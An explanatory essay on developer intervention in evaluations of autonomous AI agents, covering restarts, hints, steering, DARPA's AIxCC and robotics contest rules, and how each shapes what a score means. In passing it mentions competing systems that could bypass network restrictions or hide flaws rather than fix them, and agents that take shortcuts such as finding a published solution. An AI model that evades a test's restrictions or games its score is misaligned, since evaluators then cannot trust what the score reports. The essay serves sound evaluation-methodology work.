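# Developer intervention during evaluations of autonomous AI agents: rules, evidence and trade-offs

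## What is developer intervention, and what can a score be a measure of?

An autonomous AI agent consists of an AI model and the software that runs it, and uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Companies, universities and government institutes test these agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. An attempt can last hours or days, during which a server may go down, the agent may repeat the same mistake, or a website may require proof that its visitor is human. Developer intervention is any human action during an attempt, or on a failed one, that changes what the agent does or what the testers count. It includes both restarting a dead process and telling the agent the answer.

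Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex play ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. The median game took almost four and a half hours, and the longest took 53 hours. Occasionally the Codex process froze, or quit because of a runtime or service error. The game server kept running, so the position in the game was preserved, and the agent's note files also survived. But a new process would start without the conversation, which was the record of prompts, observations and replies the model had been working from.

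Rodionov had a recovery script ready for a crash. If a team has no script and the agent's process dies four hours into a game, the team can count the game as a failure, start again from the first level, launch a new process on the old files and ask the agent to work out where it was, or look for the cause of the crash and remove it. Someone who has been watching may also want to tell the agent as it restarts that it has misread one of the rules for the past hour.

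### Agents, runs and the people around them

The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, memory and prompts, and carries out the actions the model chooses. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) divides the scaffold into general equipment, such as a command line and a file system, and equipment that a developer has built for one family of tasks.

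A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to final result. Software called the evaluation harness hands out the task, records the agent's steps and grades the outcome. Testers call a breakdown in the harness, the network or the hosting an infrastructure failure. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts a task as failed if the agent uses up its budget without solving it, but treats a temporary fault in the network or the model service as an interruption to the run.

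Real crashes can be harder to classify. Suppose the process in the opening case died because a program the agent had written used up the machine's memory. The machine failed, but the agent caused the failure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a milder form of this problem in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, where part of the scaffold crashed while their agent was publishing an iPhone app. They classified the crash as an infrastructure problem and described that as a judgment call.

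The developer builds the system, the evaluator scores it, and the operator looks after it while it runs. One team may fill all three roles, as in Rodionov's experiments. The person best placed to repair the agent then also has a stake in its score.

### The kinds of intervention

The list below begins with actions that only give the agent another chance and ends with actions that are part of the solution.

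1. Restart. The team begins the task again from the start and discards earlier progress. In *SWE-Residual*, a restart after an infrastructure fault uses a fresh copy of the same initial state, so that the agent carries nothing over. It does get another attempt, which is worth something, because the same agent may fail a task on one run and pass it on the next.

2. Resume. The team continues a stopped run from its last saved state. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes how this works in Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute. At intervals Inspect saves the agent's messages, selected folders and the history of the run, and after a crash it loads them into a fresh container, the sealed environment in which the agent works. Programs that were running inside the container do not come back. Rodionov's recovery script did something between a restart and a resume, since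 it kept the game and the files but opened a new conversation.

3. Repair of the environment. A person restores something that the task was supposed to provide, such as a missing file or a working server. The fault may also lie in the grading. In Hawk, the testing platform of the independent evaluator METR, a team can mend a scoring program that crashes on a particular submission and then score the saved work, as METR's *Checkpointing & resume* explains. The agent itself stays as it was.

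4. Clearing an obstacle. A person gets the agent past something that is in its way but is not the subject of the test. The usual example is a CAPTCHA, the small puzzle with which a website tells people from programs. Nothing is broken here: the site works as its owners intend, and it intends to keep programs out. Whether the obstacle is incidental depends on the test. For an agent that is supposed to open accounts on the web by itself, the CAPTCHA is part of the job.

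5. Patch of the scaffold. A developer changes the prompts, the tools or the control software to remove a cause of failure. The model stays the same, but the system under test becomes a different one, and the difference can show in the score. Rodionov changed a single instruction so that it encouraged the agent to stop and report difficulties, after which a script sent the agent back to work. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings.

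6. Hint. A person gives the agent a piece of information about the task. It may be very short and still decide the result. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success. They have in mind agents that find shortcuts, such as a published solution, but a hint can have the same effect. In a game that tests whether the player can discover the rules, a person who discloses a rule has removed some of the need to discover anything.

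7. Steering. A person goes on giving advice or instructions while the agent works. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the user redirects subgoals and strategy and the agent keeps control of the low-level actions. Inspect has controls for this: an operator can interrupt an agent in the middle of a step and send it a message. The agent can also start the exchange if the testers have given it a tool for asking questions, according to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*.

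8. Taking over a step. A person does a piece of the work and hands the task back. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model that people and agents developed together, distinguishes whoever diagnoses a difficulty from whoever carries out the revision. Someone who steers may do only the diagnosis. Someone who takes over also makes the change, and that part of the result is then human work.

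This order is rough. A person who types in a password takes over a step but contributes almost nothing, while a five-word hint can be enough to win the game. The order also leaves out selection. If a team restarts only the runs that are going badly, it tells the agent nothing about the task, but the score partly reflects the team's knowledge of which runs to abandon.

### Between runs and during a run

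Whether a patch counts as ordinary development or as intervention depends on when the developer makes it. If a developer reads the record of a failed run, rewrites a clumsy tool and restarts the agent from the beginning, that is ordinary development, because every run after the change comes from one system that the developer can describe and someone else could run. Evaluators who want to allow such work without contaminating the score let people improve the agent on a development set of tasks and score it on a separate test set.

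When a developer patches an agent's scaffold in the middle of a run, the result comes from both versions of the system. For example, the old scaffold might run for the first four hours and the new one for the rest. The developer also chooses when to make the change after seeing what has gone wrong. Running either version from the start might give a quite different result.

Software for resuming runs can hide this problem because, at most, it checks whether a run can continue, not whether its score still means the same thing. In Hawk, a team may resume a run with a new scoring program or new limits on tokens, the units of text testers use to measure an agent's consumption. METR lists both changes as safe, meaning only that the saved run will load, and warns that changing the agent will break it. But an agent that receives a larger budget halfway through has taken a different test from one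 that had to stop at the original limit.

Automatic help differs from help that a person decides to give during a run. Rodionov's recovery script started a new process after a crash or half an hour without activity, up to ten times in a game, and sent the agent a prompt asking it to reconstruct the situation. No one made a decision at the time. A script like this is part of the setup with which the run began, so the score measures the agent with that setup. If an operator types the same prompt by hand because the agent seems to be in trouble and the moment seems right, the run also depends on the operator's judgment.

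### Three things that a score can measure

A construct is the property that a tester wants to measure. Knowing which of three constructs a tester has in mind makes most disputes about intervention easier to follow.

*Unaided performance* is what the system does when no one intervenes after the run begins. It is the natural measure for a buyer who plans to leave the agent alone overnight. Testers still have to decide what counts as part of the system. A hosting crash is a product failure if a company sells the agent and its hosting as one product, but a fault in the test setup if the tester wants to measure the agent alone.

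*Reachable capability* is what a system could do after a plausible amount of further elicitation, which means work to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or more training. People who worry about misuse tend to ask for this measure, since a determined user would keep trying after an error. Kapoor and colleagues make a related distinction between average performance and the upper bound, which is what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to get around incidental failures. They add that a single success under favourable conditions shows that something is feasible but is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

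A score can measure *the performance of a person and an agent together*, in which case the human is part of what is being tested. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) define team evaluation as assessing one or more people and one or more agents as a single system working towards a common objective. They want much more of it, but they do not propose abandoning tests of the AI alone, which they think answer a different question.

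Suppose again that the agent's own program used up the memory and killed the process. An engineer raises the memory limit and resumes the run from the saved files. If the score is meant to measure unaided performance, this repair is wrong, because the agent caused the crash and an unattended system would have stayed down. If it is meant to measure reachable capability, the repair is right, because anyone who wanted the game finished would make the same change in a few minutes, and a score of zero would mostly reflect the memory setting. (METR calls an easily fixed failure "spurious" if it reflects no real limit of capability.) If it is meant to measure the person and agent together, the repair is part of the team's work, as long as the evaluator counts the engineer's time.

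Now suppose the host machine had rebooted for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the team restarts from the first level. An evaluator measuring unaided performance can accept the restart, because no human intervenes in the new run. An evaluator measuring the person and agent together should not accept it, because hardly anyone at work would discard four hours of usable progress. The engineer's remark about the misread rule is suitable only when measuring the person and agent together. The remark is help, so the agent's performance is no longer unaided. The resulting score is also poor evidence of what the model could reach, because the engineer made the discovery that the game was testing.

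### Three kinds of validity

*Construct validity* is the standard term for the degree to which a score is evidence about the property that a test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) advise designers to measure only that property. A rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also includes a check on whether a test can distinguish its construct from similar ones. A score that mixes unaided runs with steered ones would fail this check.

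*Internal validity* concerns whether a difference between two results comes from the thing the tester varied or from something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to trials in which some people get access to an AI system and others do not, but it also applies to a comparison of two agents, where uneven help is an obvious alternative explanation. Even a repair that looks neutral can undermine internal validity. Inspect can rerun only the tasks that ended in an error and keep the others, as UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes. Rodionov decided against replacing only the games lost to irrecoverable crashes because a struggling agent plays for longer, and a longer game has more chances to crash. Replacing only those games would tend to remove the hard, low-scoring ones and raise the average.

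*External validity* concerns which other people, tasks and settings a finding holds for. The engineer who wrote an agent's scaffold may do very well working with the agent, but a customer who has never seen the scaffold may not.

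## What happens when no one may touch the system during a contest?

The simplest rule is to forbid all intervention. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run two large contests this way. In both, teams built systems to find security flaws in software and could not intervene once a round had begun.

The first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016, and its systems attacked and defended programs that the organisers had built for the purpose. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) explain why people were kept out. Tools such as vulnerability scanners rely on signatures, which are descriptions of known problems that human analysts work out by reasoning about software. DARPA wanted machines that could do this reasoning themselves, and an analyst who stepped in during play would have been doing it for them.

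The AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) kept the rule that no one may touch the systems during the contest, but moved to real open-source software and gave the teams access to large language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse its final, held in the summer of 2025. Some of them helped organise the contest, and others built competing systems. Seven systems ran for almost six days (about 143 hours). Each received a program's source code and earned points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash, and more points for a patch. Here, a patch is the system's fix to the flawed program, not a developer's change to the scaffold.

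### How a round worked

The finalists had to enter four rounds, and only the last was scored. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled the exhibition rounds to open on April 1, May 6 and June 5, and the scored round on June 26. All four followed the same procedure.

Before a round, each team installed its system in a cloud account that DARPA paid for, used only for that round. At the opening time, the system had to be running and pass a health check, an automatic query confirming that it was ready for work. The version it reported had to match the one the team had filed with the organisers.

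The organisers then revoked the team's access to its own account. This enforced the ban on intervention, because engineers could not log in even if they suspected a crash. From then on, the organisers' server sent challenges to the system, which returned its answers. The system could reach approved language models and the files it needed to build the software under test, but very little else on the internet.

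In the final, each system had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. If it overspent either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards counted. No one could switch off a process that was wasting money, so teams had to plan for runaway spending as well as crashes.

During the round, each system sent the organisers telemetry, a running record of its activity that included its use of language models. Each team received its own record after the round, and teams got their cloud accounts back within a week. DARPA delayed returning the accounts to encourage teams to build good telemetry and learn from it. The organisers also audited the submissions, partly by hand, and could disqualify a team whose system had, for example, bypassed the network restrictions or hidden flaws instead of fixing them.

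After each exhibition round, the teams repaired whatever had broken before entering the next. The exhibition rounds served as a development set under realistic conditions, and the final served as the test set. Real-world trials of agents use dry runs in a similar way. The organisers needed the practice too. They had held several internal rounds between January and March, and Zhang and colleagues report that the exhibition rounds led both teams and organisers to make changes that prevented failures in the final.

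### When something unforeseen goes wrong

DARPA also wrote an arbitration process for problems that the rules did not cover. Organisers who could not settle an issue during a round would take it to DARPA's leadership with a list of possible actions. The leadership could choose one or ask the teams to vote. For a vote, the organisers would post the issue and the options in a shared channel, the teams would have 24 hours to consider them, and each team's lead would then vote. The programme manager would break a tie. The stated purpose was to avoid any appearance of bias by the organisers.

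This process could hardly have saved a crashed system. No challenge in the final stayed open for more than 12 hours, so any challenge open when the trouble began would have closed before the vote. The voters would also have been the team's rivals.

DARPA did not count an error against a system's accuracy if the contest server had mishandled the submission. But a team whose own machines ran out of memory bore the loss. Both are infrastructure failures, but DARPA treated the machines a system ran on as part of the system.

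### What an unattended crash costs

A challenge lasted 12 hours if the system had to search a whole program, and six if it had to examine only a recent change. Over that time the value of a proof or a patch fell steadily to half. DARPA multiplied its starting value by:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A patch was initially worth 6 points. Halfway through the challenge, the multiplier was 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the same patch earned 4.5. A proof of vulnerability was initially worth 2 points. Correctly linking a proof to its patch, which the rules called bundling, earned a bonus of half their combined value. These are the points for one flaw, excluding some smaller rewards for assessing bug reports that the organisers sent out.

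| When the system submits | Proof | Patch | Bonus for linking them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Halfway through | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| At the deadline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a system that would have solved a 12-hour challenge at once crashes just as the challenge opens. It loses 3 of the 12 points if it comes back after six hours, and all 12, plus every point in the later challenges, if it never does. If no one repairs a crash at hour 48, the system loses the remaining 95 hours of the round, whereas an operator might have limited the loss to a few points.

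The rules did not prevent a system from restarting itself with a recovery script like Rodionov's, but the teams had to program in advance whatever they would have done as operators.

### The results

Published counts of the challenges differ. Zhang and colleagues give 53, while Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, gives 48. The other five came without a harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, and the organisers did not score them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the number 63, but this counts the flaws that the organisers planted. Some challenges contained several and others none. Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43.

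The table gives the scores and the main failures that Zhang and colleagues identified.

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Failure during the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | Unavailable on every challenge from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | No activity after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | No activity after the fourth phase |
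| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | No system-wide failure identified |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | Configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | Bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | Crashed after exhausting its resources |

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and the systems in second and third place had both stopped before the fifth. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, finished with nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits. It built most of that lead after its closest competitors had stopped. It was already visibly ahead late in the second phase, so it might well have won anyway, though by less.

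The order of the next two teams is much less certain. Only 8.7 points separated them, and a system could earn 12 by promptly finding, patching and linking a single flaw. If Theori's system had kept running a little longer, Theori might have won the second prize of $3 million instead of the third prize of $1.5 million.

Accuracy also affected the ranking. DARPA multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. This barely penalizes occasional errors. The loss is negligible at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. Theori lost 16.3 points to inaccuracy, while Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Without these penalties, Theori would have finished second despite the crash. Soon after the final, before the competition data came out, Trail of Bits credited its place to accuracy. That is part of the explanation, but the gap was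 so small that Theori would also have finished second if its system had run longer.

### What the exhibition rounds caught and missed

Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* shows how much a rehearsal could matter. In the first exhibition round, the company's system, Buttercup, performed best, finding and patching a flaw in both challenges. In the second, a filename-length problem stopped it after three of 18 challenges. When the company later reproduced the round, Buttercup succeeded on all 18. If that round had been the final, the official record would have been three out of 18, although the system could handle them all. In the third round, Buttercup found or patched flaws in 20 of 26 challenges.

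In *Two-year Recap*, written about 12 hours before DARPA announced the results, lkmidas of 42-b3yond-6ug, a team from five universities, recalls that the team's system scored nothing on one or two challenges in the 2024 semifinal because of errors in building the software under test. The team's mentor then argued for putting testing and stability ahead of new ideas. Some of the researchers disagreed, but the team adopted the principle because the worst outcome it could imagine was a system that stopped working two or three days into the final.

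In the first exhibition round, the team's fuzzers stalled. These programs try huge numbers of varied inputs in search of a crash, and they had collected so many that compressing and unpacking them took too long. The team added a component to thin out the collection, but it was too slow in the second round. The system also hit limits on language-model requests, and the software that passed messages between its parts crashed under the load. Each time, the team had weeks to fix the problems. By the end of the third round, it had an almost complete system that it was happy with.

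DARPA changed the scoring rules in its final guide, issued on June 6, one day after the third exhibition round had opened. The guide included new rulings on duplicate submissions. Duplicate patches would lower a system's accuracy, so the team 42-b3yond-6ug wrote two new components to filter out duplicates and submit the rest. It finished them shortly before the deadline, when there was no exhibition round left to test them in.

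In the final, this team earned more points for proofs of vulnerability than anyone except Team Atlanta, but a bug in its patch submission system left it with only 14.2 points for patches, and it came sixth. Zhang and colleagues do not trace the bug to the late components, but the timing suggests that those components may have caused it. Rehearsals are a good substitute for repairs during the contest only if the rules and the system stay the same afterwards.

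Practice rounds also need to be large enough. Trail of Bits describes three exhibition rounds, with 2, 18 and 26 challenges, before a final with 53. Some of the failures in the final were of a kind that appears only under heavy load. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources. Other systems filled their disks or memory while building Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code.

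Team Atlanta, which won, was nervous too, and wrote afterwards that "a single bug can be fatal". One line of code stopped its system from patching harnesses, which it identified by the word "fuzz" in the file path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that every project name in the organisers' integration test began with "ossfuzz", so the system would have treated everything as a harness and patched nothing. The team fixed the bug in time, and later found that it would have done no harm because none of the projects in the final had such a name.

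Team Atlanta protected itself mainly through redundancy. It built three systems for finding flaws, with different methods and few shared parts, so that if one failed the others could carry on. It also divided the work among machines so that a module that failed on one harness did not affect the rest. The most cautious of the three systems found 73% of the proofs that the team submitted. Such redundancy uses a lot of computing. Team Atlanta spent 87% of its cloud budget, while Trail of Bits spent about 22% and paid less for each point it scored.

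### Reliability and capability in one number

One argument for the strict rule is that it treats everyone equally. If teams could restart their systems, the organisers would have to decide who may do it, how soon and after which failures. Some robotics contests make those decisions and penalise teams for a reset. In a six-day round, allowing restarts would also favour teams with enough people to monitor their systems overnight. 42-b3yond-6ug had about 15 full-time members, whereas a smaller team would have had to leave its system unwatched while its members slept. DARPA's rules avoid the problem by barring all teams' engineers from intervening.

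The rule also makes it clear that when a system finds and patches a flaw, it did the work itself. No one has to read a log and argue about whether an engineer's remark gave the answer away. That clarity mattered a good deal in a contest that was meant to show that machines can do this work alone and that paid the winner $4 million.

The objection is that the score combines a system's ability to find flaws with its ability to keep running, and many people would like to know these separately. A system may score zero on a challenge because it could not find the flaw or because it was no longer running. Zhang and colleagues warn that stability problems confound comparisons of capability. They consider the scores on Java programs more informative, because the organisers released almost all the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still working. On Java alone, Team Atlanta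 scored 122.1, Theori 106.3 and Trail of Bits 63.8. Theori therefore looks close to Team Atlanta, the overall winner, and well ahead of Trail of Bits, which beat it overall. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Team Atlanta's system was unavailable on one Java project, which contained seven of the planted flaws.

Zhang and colleagues ran some basic tools on the challenges in the laboratory to judge how difficult they were. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The researchers gave two fairly simple coding agents a working proof for every flaw, and one patched 31 flaws and the other 33. They conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three.

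However, no one built that system. The laboratory tools ran only on harnesses with a known flaw, had three attempts at each, and did not have to manage dozens of challenges at once, which is where several finalists failed. The finalists also showed technical strength, together producing proofs for 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that many of the missing points were within reach of simple methods, so a low score in the final is weak evidence that a team's methods were poor.

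DARPA's organisers would probably reply that they set out to measure reliability as well as methods. Their guide's objectives include producing software that can move into real use, and it says that scoring should reward potential real-world value to open-source maintainers. A maintainer who installs a security system wants it to be still running on the fifth day. On this view, a system that stops on the third day deserves a low score.

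This is a good defence of how DARPA awarded the prizes, but a weaker defence of exactly how much a crash lowered a team's score, because a maintainer who found the system stopped would usually restart it. The final measured how useful each system would be to someone who did not check it for six days. For anyone who checks once a day, the scores of Trail of Bits and Theori are probably too low.

Researchers who want to separate the two properties can, in principle, repair a finalist's system and run it again, because DARPA has opened an archive for the finalists' code, the challenges and the contest infrastructure. This takes some work. Team Atlanta notes that the competition version of its system needs a large cloud installation, and has started on a version for a single workstation. For future contests, Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers design telemetry that researchers can use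 to explain failures afterwards, and enter simple systems of their own for comparison.

A student contest has since kept the rule but tests less engineering. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026* (2026) forbids human intervention once a scored run has begun, as did CSAW's 2025 contest for automated hacking agents. But the organisers provide the evaluation software, which they took over from Team Atlanta, and a starter kit with two working systems, so that students can spend their time on how a system searches for flaws and repairs them. Teams still have to keep their systems running, but they have much less to build, so less can break.

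CSAW also enforces the rule differently. The students start their own systems on the official evaluation software and upload the results within a 48-hour round, so they are physically able to step in. Each team must freeze a copy of its code before the round and hand over records of what its agents did, and the organisers then rerun the frozen code as part of an audit. This is far cheaper than managing a cloud account for every team, but it provides weaker evidence that nobody intervened. Because results vary from run to run, an honest team may not be able to reproduce its score, and a team that secretly ran its system several times and uploaded the best attempt might pass the audit.

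## What happens when a contest lets people help at a price?

Many robotics contests let people help a robot in trouble but penalise the team in time or points. A robot that falls over ten minutes into an hour-long course can then carry on, whereas in the cyber contests, which banned intervention, a system that stopped stayed idle until the end. Organisers who allow help have to decide which kinds to penalise, and by how much.

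### The ten-minute reset

After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, DARPA set up its Robotics Challenge to develop robots for places too dangerous for people. At the finals in June 2015, 23 teams competed for $3.5 million. Each robot had one hour to drive a small car, get out of it, go through a door, close a valve, cut a hole in a wall, carry out a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs (New Atlas, 2015). Each task was worth one point. Each team had two runs and kept the better one, and DARPA ranked teams with equal points by time.

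The operators sat out of sight of the course and used a link that DARPA had deliberately degraded. Inside the simulated building, the link was about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*. Operators could steer as much as the link allowed without losing points. They typically marked an object such as the valve in a camera image and let the robot work out the movements. DARPA wanted robots that work under human supervision, so the score measured people and robot together from the start.

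If a robot fell and could not get up, its team could go onto the course and move it back to the start of the task. This was called a reset, and it carried a ten-minute penalty. The rule was meant to simulate sending in a second robot. At a real disaster site nobody could walk in and pick up the first one, but rescuers might have another, which would need time to arrive and would have to start the task from the beginning.

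The simulation was in some ways easier for teams than a real replacement, because they did not have to own a second robot and the first one never blocked the doorway. It was also harder in one way, because a reset robot carried on with whatever the fall had broken, while a real replacement would have arrived undamaged. MIT's robot broke a forearm in a fall on the first day and had to skip the cutting task.

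Some competitors thought the rule was too generous. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues argue that robots are useless for disaster recovery if people have to rescue them. Their team, WPI-CMU, a joint entry from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, had needed no resets. Their objection is convincing for a site with only one robot. But a rescue service with several could tolerate losing one, and a delay is then a reasonable stand-in for that loss.

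### When to accept a reset

Eight tasks in 60 minutes leave an average of 7.5 minutes each, so the ten-minute penalty takes up the time for about 1.3 tasks (10 / 7.5). If the robot falls halfway through an average task, it also has to repeat 3.75 minutes of work, and the total loss is about 1.8 tasks' worth of time.

The alternative is to let the robot try to get up, with its operators helping over the link. Suppose that it has to repeat *d* minutes of work after a reset, that an attempt to recover takes *t* minutes, and that the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the team takes the reset anyway. The expected costs in minutes are:

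reset at once = 10 + d

try first = t + (1 − p)(10 + d)

Trying first is better when t is less than p(10 + d), where t is the length of the attempt in minutes, p is its chance of success and d is the minutes of work to repeat. If there are two minutes of work to repeat, a three-minute attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 25%, and a six-minute attempt is worth making when its chance is above 50%.

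This calculation holds early in the hour, when every minute is worth about the same. Near the end, the choice depends on whether enough time remains to finish another task. Suppose that a robot falls as it begins its last task, which takes 7.5 minutes. With 18 minutes left, the team should take the reset immediately if it cares mainly about the point. That leaves eight minutes, which is enough, whereas a failed three-minute recovery attempt followed by a reset would leave only five. With 12 minutes left, a reset would leave only two minutes, so the team should try to recover however poor the odds.

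Counting only each team's better run also affected how much risk a team should take. After the first day, IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* predicted that more robots would try to get up by themselves on the second day, when teams had less to lose.

### Two teams that avoided resets

CHIMP, a robot from another Carnegie Mellon team, fell sideways in the doorway on the first day. It lay there for minutes, then got up without anyone touching it, but with help from its remote operators. Its automatic routine for getting up could not work at that angle, so the operators moved its limbs until it flopped onto its belly, and the routine then got it up. Under the rules, the only penalty for taking over this step was the time it took.

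CHIMP completed all eight tasks in 55 minutes and 15 seconds, with less than five minutes left. A reset would have saved the time it spent on the floor but added ten minutes and some repeated work. If CHIMP had been down for less than about five and a quarter minutes, a reset would have made it run out of time on the stairs. It would then have scored seven points and probably lost the $500,000 third prize to NimbRo Rescue, which scored seven in 34 minutes.

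The WPI-CMU team tried to keep its robot, a two-legged humanoid called an Atlas, from ever falling, because it believed a fall would wreck the robot. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* that the team moved slowly and wrote software to predict falls. When the software detected a force that might push the robot over, it froze the robot so that the operators could work out what to do.

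On the first day, the operators noticed that one of the robot's feet had landed badly on the rough ground, across two concrete blocks, and stopped the robot before it fell. On the second day, its right forearm failed during the cutting task. The drill wedged in the wall and pushed the robot backwards, but the software stopped the robot in time and the operators recovered it.

WPI-CMU scored 14 of 16 points over the two days, losing one point on the cutting task each day. It was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a reset. DARPA counted only each team's better run, so performing equally well on both days did not improve a team's rank. WPI-CMU finished seventh because it was the slowest of the four teams that scored seven points on their better day.

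WPI-CMU may also have lost a place because DARPA's own equipment failed. On the first day a circuit overload cut the links for 15 minutes, and the organisers restarted the affected tasks and credited the time. On the second day WPI-CMU lost its link for at least six minutes in an area where it should have had full communications, and that time counted against it. Its second-day run, the better of its two, took 56:06. With six minutes credited, it would have taken 50:06, beating MIT's 50:25 and putting the team sixth.

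### What a price does to the operators

A time penalty also affects how people behave before anything goes wrong. Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams to report what had caused their falls and delays. Each of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast, but hurrying seems to have made the operators perform worse. If so, a time penalty may cause some of the mistakes it penalizes.

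The team from IHMC, a Florida research institute, reported the opposite effect. It said its robot walked faster and fell less often when a fall was not fatal, because its operators' attitudes changed. Operators might therefore drive better under a moderate penalty for help than under a ban on it. This evidence is thin because it rests on one team's impression and on teams' explanations of their own failures, but it is a reason not to assume that a harsher penalty makes people more careful in a useful way.

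### Paying with distance, or with autonomy

DARPA has since used other penalties for human help. In the final of its Subterranean Challenge, in September 2021, robots explored tunnels, caves and underground rooms and reported the location of objects such as backpacks and simulated survivors. In the final of its Triage Challenge, scheduled for November 2026, drones and ground robots will find and assess casualties, represented by actors and manikins. The table compares the rules for the three contests. The Triage entries follow the June 2026 rules, which DARPA revised in August.

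| Contest | Remote control | Physical help during a run | If a robot cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, 2015 | Operators, without penalty | The team may lift it on the course | Ten minutes and the task again |
| Subterranean, 2021 | One supervisor, without penalty | Up to four crew members, only in the staging area | It stays where it is |
| Triage, 2026 | Supervisors and operators, but counted against autonomy | Crew members, only in the launch zone | It stays where it is and uses up a place |

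DARPA's *Competition Rules* (2021) for the Subterranean Challenge let the crew replace batteries, repair robots and even change their software during a run, with no deduction. But no team member could enter the course, so a robot had to come back by itself first. If it developed a fault ten minutes from the entrance, the round trip would take up a third of the 60-minute final run, before any repair. The organisers did not have to set a time penalty, because the time lost rose with the robot's distance from the entrance. But the consequences varied widely, from a short delay for a software fault near the entrance to the loss of the robot if it broke a leg deep in a tunnel.

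The rules also separated repair from steering. The supervisor could see the maps and camera images and send instructions to the robots. The crew could see only technical information, such as battery status, and could not connect to a robot once it had left. The weak point was that the crew and the supervisor could talk freely. In the Triage Challenge's tests of single skills, the two groups work in different places and speak over DARPA's radios, and DARPA disqualifies the run if they describe the course or the casualties. A team could again have a new attempt if something outside its control, such as the weather, had stopped the run, but not if its own robot had failed.

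DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for the Triage Challenge forbid anyone to help with the medical assessment. An operator may not mark a region of interest in an image, or even confirm one that the system proposes. Operators may take over the driving and flying, but they incur a penalty. DARPA says its priority is better detection of injuries, not better robots, so it allows no help with the ability it most wants to measure.

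Human help counts against a team's autonomy. Whenever someone picks up a control stick or steps up to the control computer, the time is counted as remote control, with a minimum of 15 seconds per occasion. To qualify for the main event, in which the robots assist human medics, a team must be among the top four and have run without remote control for at least 80% of each run in the first three skill tests. This allows six minutes of remote control in a 30-minute run, or at most 24 brief takeovers, and one minute in a five-minute run, or at most four.

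With a threshold like this, the penalty for a takeover depends on the team's current level of autonomy. One more takeover may have no effect at 90% autonomy, but at exactly 80% it loses the team its chance at the grand prize. Below 80%, the team has already lost that chance, so further takeovers don't affect it. The threshold also gives operators a reason to hesitate when a robot behaves dangerously, because taking control for safety uses up the same allowance. DARPA counters this by ending the run if a robot hits a casualty.

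DARPA also planned a bonus for every minute of autonomy in the main event. In June, five months before the final, it had not yet decided how many points a minute would be worth.

### When a restart cancels earlier penalties

In one student contest, teams build machines that carry out a series of steps, and anyone who touches a machine after it starts incurs a penalty. Minnesota State University, Mankato's *Human Intervention* sets the penalty at three points per step, however often the team touches the machine during that step. According to the university's *Restart*, a team whose machine has stalled may start again once per round for a five-point penalty, and the restart cancels all earlier intervention penalties.

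A team that has helped with one step has lost three points, so it should normally carry on. After helping with two steps it has lost six, whereas it would lose only five by restarting and then completing a run without help. If the team has helped with *k* steps and expects to help with *m* after a restart, it can expect a better score from restarting when 3k is greater than 5 + 3m, even if the present run would need no further help.

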